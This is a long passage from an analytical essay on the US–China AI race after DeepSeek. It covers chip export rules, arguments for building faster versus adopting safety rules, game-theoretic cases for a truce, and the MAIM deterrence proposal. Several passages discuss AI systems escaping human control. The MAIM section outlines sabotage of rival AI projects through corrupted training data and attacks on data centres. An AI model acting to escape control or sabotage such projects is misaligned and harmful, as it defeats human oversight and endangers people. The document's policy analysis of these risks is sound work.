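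The larger change came in November 2026, days after Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive amid allegations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though it exempts many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already provide that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

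Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure American rules use for a chip's computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same processing power, so a cluster that size would be well over the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore stay under it by renting from several unconnected operators, but would struggle to combine their chips in one large training run.

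The government's reasons for the rule are about power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to national security and American leadership in the technology. Johnson quotes the rule's text, which is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. That would lengthen the American lead whatever the motive, but the announcement includes no request that American developers do anything with the extra time.

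On 20 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. At the end of 2026 the United States had strict rules on renting chips but still permitted the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s, though very few had been delivered under the policy. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the H200 policy was hard to enforce and would help China develop better frontier models. For now, decisions by Beijing and Nvidia limit that help more than the policy does.

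### Amodei's forecasts in hindsight

Events have begun to test Amodei's January 2025 prediction that rising costs would soon end the "crossover point", his term for the moment when several companies could build good reasoning models.

He was right that R1's near-tie with o1 would not last, but the number of companies that can build good reasoning models did not shrink. In 2026 DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all released models that testers placed within about eight months of the American frontier. These companies kept competing on a small fraction of the American companies' budgets, although he had forecast that rising costs would force them out. They probably had some help from American models and rented chips, which he had not taken into account.

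His second prediction was that access to millions of chips would decide whether China had the most powerful AI. The quantities involved have moved a long way since DeepSeek's first models:

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's training run for V3 | 2,048 |
| DeepSeek's reported total, January 2025 | 50,000 |
| H200-class chips approved for sale to companies with Chinese ties, by May 2026 | 879,868 |
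| H200-class chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell them | more than 3.4 million |

Full approval of the requests would have given China its millions of chips with Washington's consent. Amodei had worried mainly about smuggling and loopholes, and had said that only enforced controls could keep the chips out. In 2026 the American government approved a large sale, but China's own import policy held up most of it. That policy is an unreliable basis for a safety margin, because Beijing can issue more import licences whenever it decides it needs the chips.

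Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the frontier without millions of advanced chips, and having more chips has not guaranteed other companies a place there. Amazon makes its own AI chips and has far more computing power than any Chinese start-up, but in December 2026 its open model Ergo was about six months behind the frontier, twice as far as Moonshot's best model. The comparison is only suggestive, because Amazon may not have put most of its resources into Ergo. But it fits the rest of the record, in which the American lead in months has not grown much despite a large increase in the American advantage in compute.

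Amodei could reply that his prediction was about a later stage, when AI systems do most of the research and the number of chips determines how many of them can work at once. Anthropic's *2028* paper makes this case, arguing that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so an advantage in compute leads to an advantage in methods, and that this effect will strengthen as models do more of the work. If that is correct, the present lead in months is a poor guide to how much the controls will matter. A follower could stay close for years and then fall behind quickly once AI research is automated.

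Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. Starting in February 2027, the November rule will restrict the chips Chinese companies can rent, and models trained without those chips will appear some months later. Even if the rule works as intended, it will have less than a year to lengthen the American lead before Amodei expected that lead to matter most.

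## The response that the United States must build faster

Chip controls lengthen a lead by slowing the follower, but a leader can also try to speed up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do so on the evening of 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out and the day Nvidia's shares crashed. He called R1 impressive for its price and said OpenAI would obviously deliver much better models. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes the rest of his post, which said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and "we will pull up some releases", meaning that OpenAI would bring them forward.

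Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning who led the writing of the first International AI Safety Report, feared this kind of reaction. *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, a Sky News report of 5 February (Clarke, 2025), quotes him as saying that people were focused on who would win and were neglecting how to avoid building "something that blows up in our face". He also said that military and economic races unavoidably lead people to cut corners on ethics, responsibility and safety.

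Bengio's warning fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. But he goes further than the theory in calling the outcome "unavoidable", since in Fudenberg and Koh's model two evenly matched firms may both pause if the danger is great enough. Altman's post is only weak evidence for Bengio's warning, because a company can bring a release forward by moving staff onto it as well as by shortening its tests.

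Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was much less worried than Bengio. He thought language models were far less intelligent than people believed, and that DeepSeek had shown that nobody would dominate AI for long. He told Sky News that if the United States closed itself off, innovation would happen somewhere else. If progress spreads as easily as he thought, building faster might not produce a longer lead either.

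### From a thin lead to lighter rules

OpenAI used the episode to support its policy requests in March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that R1 was at best equal to several American models but mattered as "a gauge of the state of this competition". He concluded that the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing".

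Many of the requests that followed would have suited OpenAI regardless of what DeepSeek did. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and Lehane wanted federal law to override state rules for companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership. He cited SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, as an example of such a rule. He argued that state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also asked the government to protect the training of models on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American ones could not, he wrote, the race would be "effectively over". His other requests included new power lines, faster permits for energy projects and quicker government purchases of AI.

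Under Lehane's plan, federal agencies would test models for safety at secure sites, help write standards for safeguarding them, and share classified intelligence about threats. But companies could decline to take part, and those that accepted would gain protection from state safety laws. He treated binding safety rules as something that would shrink the US lead. He wanted that lead so that AI built on democratic principles would prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI".

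Lehane also wrote that artificial general intelligence was approaching and that each improvement in AI was taking less time than the last. Aschenbrenner had started from much the same forecast and concluded that developers might need to stop for several months at the critical point. Lehane never proposed that developers delay a model, and he presented the acceleration as a source of prosperity.

The Trump administration had chosen speed before the DeepSeek panic began. An executive order of 23 January 2025, which Lehane quotes, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI. Vice President JD Vance took that policy to an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses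 the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). In his best-known line, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), and he went on to say that building power plants and chip factories would win it.

Vance, too, saw safety as a burden, but some of his objections to regulation had nothing to do with China or the size of the American lead. He thought restrictions would unfairly protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology. DeepSeek's releases gave the administration another argument for a policy it already had.

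The White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025, six months after R1. Its introduction, "Winning the Race", calls on the United States to win in AI "just like we won the space race" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025), so the comparison with Sputnik had become official policy. In a signed epigraph, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

The first and longest of the plan's three parts covers innovation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as clearly deregulatory, with the Office of Management and Budget leading a government-wide search for rules to revise or repeal. Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership* quotes the administration's reason, that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

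The administration was friendlier to safety research, which would not delay anyone, than to safety rules, which might. The same part of the plan has sections on investing in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and on building up the testing of AI systems. Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* lists interpretability and safety standards among the ways the plan seeks to secure American leadership, and notes that the plan would restrict funding for states with "onerous" AI regulations.

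Some people who wanted faster building did not want deregulation. In February 2025 Ferguson argued on the opinion site Project Syndicate that a strong democratic lead justified mobilising government and business on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He called R1 the predictable result of a Western policy failure and put much of the blame on the AI industry's arrogance, shortsightedness and greed. He wanted the lead because of "the risks involved in the race". That phrase can cover accidents as well as a Chinese victory, so he came closer than Lehane or Vance to giving safety as a reason for the lead.

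A state-led mobilisation would have one advantage for safety, because a government in charge of the whole effort could slow it down without any American company losing ground to another. Competing companies can't easily arrange this among themselves. It is less certain that the government would slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany, the rival that had prompted it, surrendered in May 1945.

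### A lead that must always widen

*America Is Winning the AI Race* goes furthest in arguing for speed. The essay appeared in autumn 2025 in The American Mind, a publication of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. It puts the United States far ahead, with 40 notable models in 2024 to China's 15 and 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power to China's 15 per cent. But it argues that "the only safe margin is a widening one", because Chinese developers have shown that they can innovate and their government hides what they are doing, so Americans can't be sure how close they are.

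The essay is careless in places, and credits DeepSeek's R1 paper to Nvidia. The author uses "safe" to mean safe from being overtaken, and says that anything short of dominance is defeat. A country that followed this rule could never slow down to make its systems safer, because slowing down narrows the lead. It would have to build faster whether it was three months ahead, because that is too little, or two years ahead, because the margin has to keep growing. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead so that the leader could give up part of it, which this rule never allows.

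The worry about Chinese secrecy is reasonable, but it supports a much more modest policy than building faster. Suppose American officials estimate their lead at 14 months and think they could be wrong by five. They should plan as if the lead were nine months, which would still let them pause for six and keep at least three. To deal with the uncertainty, they need a reserve of a fixed size or better intelligence about Chinese laboratories, and neither has to keep growing.

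A better reply from supporters of speed is that a country three months ahead can't safely pause for six, so it should extend its lead first and slow down later. Aschenbrenner could accept this argument. Whether the plan works depends on what the country behind does while the leader extends its lead.

Suppose the leader would reach dangerous systems in 30 months at its present pace, and the follower is three months behind and moving equally fast. The leader then speeds up by a quarter.

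| | Leader reaches dangerous systems | Follower reaches them | Lead at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | month 30 | month 33 | 3 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | month 24 | month 33 | 9 months |
| Both speed up | month 24 | month 26.4 | 2.4 months |

The plan works if the leader alone speeds up. The leader gains six months, pauses for six and is still three months ahead when it resumes. But it resumes in month 30, when it would have reached the same systems without speeding up. Whatever the numbers, if the follower keeps its old pace, speeding up brings the danger forward by as many months as it adds to the lead.

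Building faster and then pausing therefore adds no time overall. It moves six months of safety work from before the dangerous systems exist to after. That could well be a good trade, because researchers would study the systems they are worried about instead of weaker predecessors. But it is a bad trade if the leader reaches month 24 and decides not to pause, because everyone would lose six months of preparation.

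If the follower speeds up too, the leader reaches the danger sooner without lengthening its lead. This is likely when the follower learns from the leader's models, as Chinese developers do to some extent. The record since R1 looks more like the table's last row than its second. American companies have increased their spending enormously, but the measured lead has not clearly grown. Supporters of building faster can answer that the lead would have disappeared without the spending. Nobody can rule that out, but preventing a lead from shrinking doesn't build the margin the plan requires.

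### What safety rules would cost

Most of the safety rules that American legislators debated in 2025 were far milder than a six-month pause. In late 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how much the rules would shorten the American lead.

Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball. All three focus on making the largest AI companies publish their safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, have annual budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the testing itself. The next big training run might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost.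 People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the real figure nearer to 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for outside audits and chip location tracking, which safety advocates would probably ask for next.

Alexander puts US computing power at ten times China's. Under the rules, an American company that could otherwise have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one about 9.8 times bigger.

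He also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a *k*-fold advantage is worth log₁₀(*k*) × 12 to 24 months, so a 2 per cent rise in costs shortens the lead by three to six days. The measured lead is shorter than the one to two years he assumes, but a loss of a few days would be hard to notice in either case.

Alexander considers the possibility that he is badly wrong and that ten rules would each add 10 per cent to costs. Costs would then be 2.6 times as high. By the same conversion, this would shorten the lead by five to ten months, which would matter a great deal. But he points out that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage from tenfold to about twofold, a loss of eight to 17 months. He finds it odd that David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", opposed safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen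 chip controls.

Some rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection would make theft by Chinese spies harder. Alexander also thinks modest rules now could prevent an accident that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher ones.

In his reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but thinks the calculation leaves out the largest burden. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that because other people have to wait for it and work around it. He argues that safety staff would slow an AI company in the same way, and that strong young researchers might prefer to work somewhere with less compliance. He also expects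 rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001.

Krishnan didn't measure this friction, and the Facebook example shows only that it exists, but its size affects how long an American lead would last. If the two countries otherwise moved at the same pace, rules that slowed American developers by 2.5 per cent would reduce the lead by about nine days a year, and a three-month lead would last a decade. A 10 per cent slowdown would reduce it by 1.2 months a year, and the same lead would be gone in two and a half years. These figures are the worst case, because a follower that depends on American models would slow down as well.

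His broader objection is that Alexander is right only in some possible futures. He names five things that matter: how fast takeoff is, how hard alignment is, how many companies share the frontier, how much regulation slows developers, and how soon China can catch up. With four possible values for each, that makes 1,024 combinations. He had the AI model Claude assign them probabilities, without suggesting that the result was accurate. He then sketched a simpler decision tree:

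| Can AI rapidly improve itself? | What else is true | What safety rules do to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The race with China is close | Disastrous if they slow developers noticeably, harmless if they don't |
| Yes | The American advantage is durable, and the best model wins | Even a six-month slowdown might be fine |
| No | The best model wins, and the American advantage is durable | Almost nothing |
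| No | The best model wins, and China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| No | The best use of models wins | Serious harm if they slow adoption, little otherwise |

A six-month slowdown for safety appears only in the scenario where the United States already has a durable lead. If AI can improve itself and the race is close, "every month matters", as Krishnan puts it. DeepSeek's releases led many people to expect that close race rather than a durable lead. The releases did not change how much a safety test costs, and in a close race, whether the rules do any harm still depends on that cost.

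The first row omits the danger that the rules are meant to reduce. If a developer loses control of a system that can improve itself, winning the race by a month is worth nothing, so the comparison should weigh the chance of losing the race against the chance of a catastrophe. Krishnan lists the difficulty of alignment among his five factors but leaves it out of the tree. Alexander's estimates cover tests and disclosure, which barely slow the leader. They show that the United States could adopt those rules without losing even a thin lead, but not that it could stop development and stay ahead.

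### The same argument after Kimi K3

Sacks kept arguing for speed in 2026. In January, while still the White House's AI czar, he warned that America might lose the AI race because of too much pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In early June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before releasing them widely. The following week Sacks, who had by then left the post, argued against going any further. He said the United States could lose the race if it created an "FDA for AI", meaning a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The country was "only six to nine months ahead", he said, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

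Sacks acknowledged some dangers, describing Anthropic's Mythos model as being at the level of a cyber weapon, and said the government should act where there was evidence of a problem. But he saw very little evidence of imminent catastrophe and thought a moral panic might lead Americans to hand the technology to China.

The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks said it was concerning that the model had won Arena's front-end coding tests. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "This is how you lose the AI race." He wanted what he called permissionless innovation, with specific risks addressed one at a time.

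Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed a very different policy, a law that would let the government block the release of frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Sacks spoke of "companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning companies that want rules that favor them.

K3 is poor evidence that regulation had made the United States lose its lead. The June framework was voluntary and Anthropic's plan was still a proposal, so neither can explain how Moonshot got so close. Sacks could say that he was warning about the future. Even then, a test before release need not shorten the lead by as much as it delays the release. A company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one, so a one-month review delays customers' access by a month and research by much less. The company would lose some revenue, which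 would leave it less money for chips.

His advice also hardly depended on the size of the lead. He gave it in June, when he thought the United States was six to nine months ahead, and again in July, when K3 seemed to have closed much of that gap. Axios notes that he had championed the same approach for years. He did not say in either month how long a lead would be enough for American developers to slow down.

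Others drew different lessons from K3. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus compared about $1 trillion of American spending on AI with what China had spent. Marcus's comparison weakens the case for building faster, because if that much money produced so small a lead, spending more may not extend it. Axios likewise thought K3 weakened the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ever-larger data centres. The same report quotes the analyst Kim Isenberg, who expected K3 to "trigger some code red" for some, which would be the reaction Bengio had warned about after R1.

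By late July the dispute had spread to open-weight models such as K3. The White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit them, and much of Silicon Valley objected. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) warned in its headline that Congress might stop America from catching up, although the Commerce Department still maintained that the United States was ahead.

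Sacks made a stronger point when he said the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". A safety test required only of American developers can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a dangerous model. Sacks took this as a reason to reject the test, but building faster in the United States wouldn't make the Chinese model safer either.

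## The response that no lead can be relied on, so the rivals should cooperate

A safety rule that binds developers in both countries needs China's consent. In March 2025, six weeks after R1's release, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued that DeepSeek had given the United States a reason to seek that consent. They were answering people who thought that China had caught up, that the first country to build AI smarter than humans would dominate the other, and that the United States therefore had to race harder.

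They doubted that China had caught up. They placed the best Chinese model a generation behind the best American one, because OpenAI had announced o3 before R1 appeared, and they cited Amodei's view that DeepSeek was on the same cost curve as everyone else. But they thought the conclusion would be wrong even if China had caught up, because both sides should want to stop a close race.

### The footrace

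Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, should run. Two runners at the same starting line should agree to cancel the race, giving up the prize to avoid the risk of death. In the same way, a state that fears permanent domination should be less willing to race the closer its rival is. States would also give up less than the runners by cancelling, because both countries could still have the growth and the medical advances that AI might bring.

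The worse losing is relative to winning, the wider the range of odds at which both sides prefer a truce. Count a win as 1, a truce as 0 and a loss as −k, where k is how bad losing is relative to how good winning is. A side with a chance p of winning expects p − k(1 − p) from racing, so it should race only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, that threshold is two-thirds, and both sides prefer a truce when each has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning. If losing is nine times as bad, the range is 10 to 90 per cent.

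By this reckoning, DeepSeek's progress mattered mainly because it gave the United States more reason to cooperate. A country far behind gains from a truce anyway, so it is the leader that needs persuading. Suppose losing is twice as bad as winning is good, and R1 cut the American chance of winning from 90 to 60 per cent. The United States should then want an agreement that it would have been right to refuse a month earlier. China would still gain from the agreement, though less than before.

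Goldstein and Salib think a race could be catastrophic for humanity, but they argue from national interest, so their case is mostly about power. Adding the risk of an accident strengthens it. Suppose one race in five ends in a disaster that both sides count as a loss. A country that would win 80 per cent of the other races then wins only 64 per cent of all races. That is below two-thirds, so even a clear favourite should accept a truce.

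### What level rivals do without an agreement

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a tie gives each side less reason to spend money on racing. They reach this claim by considering the objection to their own example that the AI race has no finishing line and a bigger lead may bring ever larger rewards. In their illustration, AI that is 5 per cent better than a rival's might bring an extra 5 per cent of world output, while AI that is 10 per cent better might bring 20 per cent. The second five points of lead would then add three times as much output as the first five.

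They say such a race has momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. A country that is already ahead therefore gains most from another step and should race harder. Two countries that are level gain least, and each can cancel the other's investment by matching it.

This reasoning includes only the immediate gain from the next step. In a race with momentum, the first step also makes the second possible. A side that is five points ahead can reach the next 15, while its rival must first make up lost ground. Extra effort during a tie may therefore have the greatest effect on who gets the large rewards.

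The economics of contests supports that view. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models competitors who don't know how soon their research will succeed and who respond to each other during the race. In its main model, both sides try harder as the gap between them narrows, and the leader tries harder than the follower. The same results hold in its second model under certain conditions.

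A best-of-three contest shows how this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each side's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total effort the two sides spend on that round. If each side weighs the cost of effort against its chance of the prize, they spend the following amounts:

| Score before the round | Effort by A | Effort by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 16 | 16 | 33 |
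| 1–0 to A | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| 1–1 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In a best-of-three contest between A and B, both sides spend heavily at 1–1 because the next round decides the winner. When A leads 1–0, winning the next round would only bring B level, with another expensive round to come, so B spends little and A can spend a bit less too. Economists call this the discouragement effect. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) gives the example of American presidential primaries, where an early result in New Hampshire can dampen the rest of the race.

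In an AI race, effort includes giving up precautions as well as spending money. Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a shorter lead means fewer precautions, supports the same conclusion as the contest. A tie without an agreement is therefore likely to be the most dangerous position, and Goldstein and Salib's second claim looks wrong.

The theory has exceptions. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model as a patent race between human players, and the players' investment mostly did not vary with the gap between them as predicted. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were far behind. The best support for Goldstein and Salib's second claim is Fudenberg and Koh's result that two level firms may both pause, but that result depends on a shared fear of disaster, not on momentum.

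In the footrace itself, a lead may also fail to discourage the player who is behind. *On Rent Dissipation* cites a 2014 result by Gelder, in which a player who falls behind may do far better than the frontrunner if the loser faces a severe penalty. If Chinese leaders equate losing the AI race with death, a long American lead might provoke a desperate effort to catch up.

All this strengthens the case for a truce, because an agreement saves most when the rivals would otherwise compete hardest. At 1–1 in the example, each side spends 25 for an even chance of winning 100, so its expected gain is 25. If they split the prize without playing, each gets 50. At 1–0 the two sides spend only 19 between them, so an agreement would save less. But anyone who recommends talks because the race is close should also plan for their failure, which would leave two level rivals racing as hard as they can.

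### Why a large lead could be dangerous

Some writers think a long lead would be dangerous even if the United States could get one. Katzke and Futerman made this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), before R1 was released. People who want a race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions and argue that they imply a race is self-defeating.

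If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished. China could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no need to race. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the data centres, electricity and staff it would need. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but that would require a dangerously close race. In that case, they write, the safety buffer "would be completely absent".

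This argument challenges the idea of a lead as a safety margin more directly than DeepSeek's releases did. After R1, the American lead seemed too short to provide much time, but Katzke and Futerman suggest that a lead long enough to provide time would also be long enough to provoke an attack. They think better security wouldn't help, because China would have more reason to destroy American research if it could no longer steal it.

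The argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. If an eight-month lead gave the United States no way to disarm China, Beijing would have little reason to risk a war over it, and American developers could use the time for safety. Aschenbrenner can't answer the argument this way, because he thinks a lead of mere months might be decisive. In *Situational Awareness* he acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially, and that each side would want to disable the other's computing clusters before it fell permanently behind. He concludes that the United States needs a longer lead, although by his own reasoning a longer lead would give China more reason to strike.

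Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, which would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system. The few people who controlled the system would also have overwhelming power over other Americans as well as over China, so a race to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

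*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the threat of attack the basis of a policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper came out in March 2025, at the height of the debate about DeepSeek, but does not mention the company. Its argument does not depend on whether China is two months or two years behind.

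"Superintelligence Strategy" expects a superpower to sabotage any rival AI project that might give the rival dominance or escape human control. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. A state would begin with espionage and then move to covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt training data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. Defence would be hard because building a large data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

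Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, and that it could produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence. The delay would give everyone time for safety research without anyone needing a lead. If they are right that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted would be hard to hold.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. The strict security that Aschenbrenner recommends to protect the American lead would therefore weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues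 accept this and recommend protecting models from terrorists, without trying to keep out the most capable states.

### How people working on AI safety revised their plans

DeepSeek had a clearer influence on people who had been counting on a lead for safety. *The Game Board has been Flipped* appeared on 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's share price crashed, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people working on AI risk discuss strategy. It lists DeepSeek among seven developments that should make them rethink their work. The others include forecasts that human-level AI would arrive sooner, the new Trump presidency and the enormous sums companies planned to spend on data centres.

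The author had last heard that the United States was about two years ahead, but now thought China was three to twelve months behind. Measurements of the gap since R1 have mostly fallen within that range. The post concludes that recent events cast doubt on any strategy that relies on a significant American lead, whether the aim is to gain a decisive advantage or to slow down and work on safety. The author's second reason, which had little to do with DeepSeek, was the belief that American companies would be unable to keep China from stealing their models any time soon.

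The author was less certain whether, if American developers slowed down, China would overtake them or remain a fast follower, and doubted that anyone would ever know with enough confidence to convince decision-makers. The author therefore thought an international agreement was much more important than before, but was unsure whether it had become more or less likely.

One reason for hope was that Trump might be better placed than other presidents to sign a binding treaty with China, just as Richard Nixon's anti-communist record had helped him open relations with Beijing. The author advised people working on AI safety to build ties with the administration and to give less weight to plans that would take years. The author also came to see chip controls as slightly less valuable, because they might not have time to work before human-level AI arrived. The author called many of these judgements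 speculative, and they are best read as one well-informed person's reaction in the first week.

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, accused AI safety advocates of failing to make such revisions. It collected predictions that later looked wrong, including one that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete in building artificial general intelligence. The author suspected that many people had supported a pause because they believed Western companies were the only serious developers.

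The replies separated questions that the post had treated as one. One reader agreed that people had been wrong to think China too far behind to matter, but said it was still only a theory that slowing the West would be pointless because China would not follow. Another pointed out that V3 and R1 had not advanced the frontier. He did not think they showed that "China" was racing to build artificial general intelligence, although he believed DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in it. A third argued that if China was a fast follower, DeepSeek's success was a reason to slow down.

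One of the people quoted, the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, had said two years earlier that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. He replied that only American companies had been driving the race at the time, and that others had since joined. He had changed his mind about the state of the world, but he did not say he had been wrong to oppose the race.

These replies fit the evidence better than the post did. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong reasoning model, so people who had dismissed China's ability needed to change their minds. But it was little evidence of whether the Chinese government wanted superintelligence, and even less of what it would accept in a negotiation, so people who thought Beijing might agree to a slowdown had no new reason to give up on one.

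### Why a treaty might not hold

Aschenbrenner had a reason to reject an agreement regardless of China's intentions. He thinks either side would be too tempted to break out of it. In *Situational Awareness* he compares AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little, but if both had disarmed completely, a country with a secret programme could have threatened everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would be more like complete disarmament, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

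Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. They assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p) for racing. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so a government that is only 12 per cent confident that its rival will hold back should still keep the agreement. This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification can be far from perfect.

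The result depends heavily on the 2. If a state that races alone gets v instead, the confidence it needs is 1/(11 − v):

| Value of racing alone (v) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| more than 10 | no level is enough |

When v is above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Aschenbrenner's breakout argument assumes that v is high. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they think even a lone racer risks a war, a loss of control or the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner and these critics therefore disagree about how much a government would value winning by itself, and R1 doesn't help settle that.

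Even fear of a catastrophe may not prevent a race. In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, so it goes ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

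Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was clear, then offer China non-interference and a share of AI's peaceful benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He cites the precedent of the United States offering help with civilian nuclear power in return for limits on nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *2028* paper likewise says that talks with Chinese experts are likely to go better if the United States has a large lead.

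They may be right that China would be more willing to sign when it was far behind. But the United States would then have less reason to offer fair terms, and by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning China would have the most reason to attack. The timing would also be poor for safety, because alignment research needs the extra time before and during the takeoff, and the United States might not know it was going to win until the takeoff was well under way. An agreement reached afterwards could limit the spread of dangerous weapons, but it couldn't make the first superintelligent systems safer.

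### What inspectors would have to check

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory, which they describe as something like a cross between DeepSeek and OpenAI. It would have one American and one Chinese chief executive, and the two governments would have equal control and take equal shares of its profits as tax revenue. Both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would need to fear a sudden leap by the other or start a war to prevent one.

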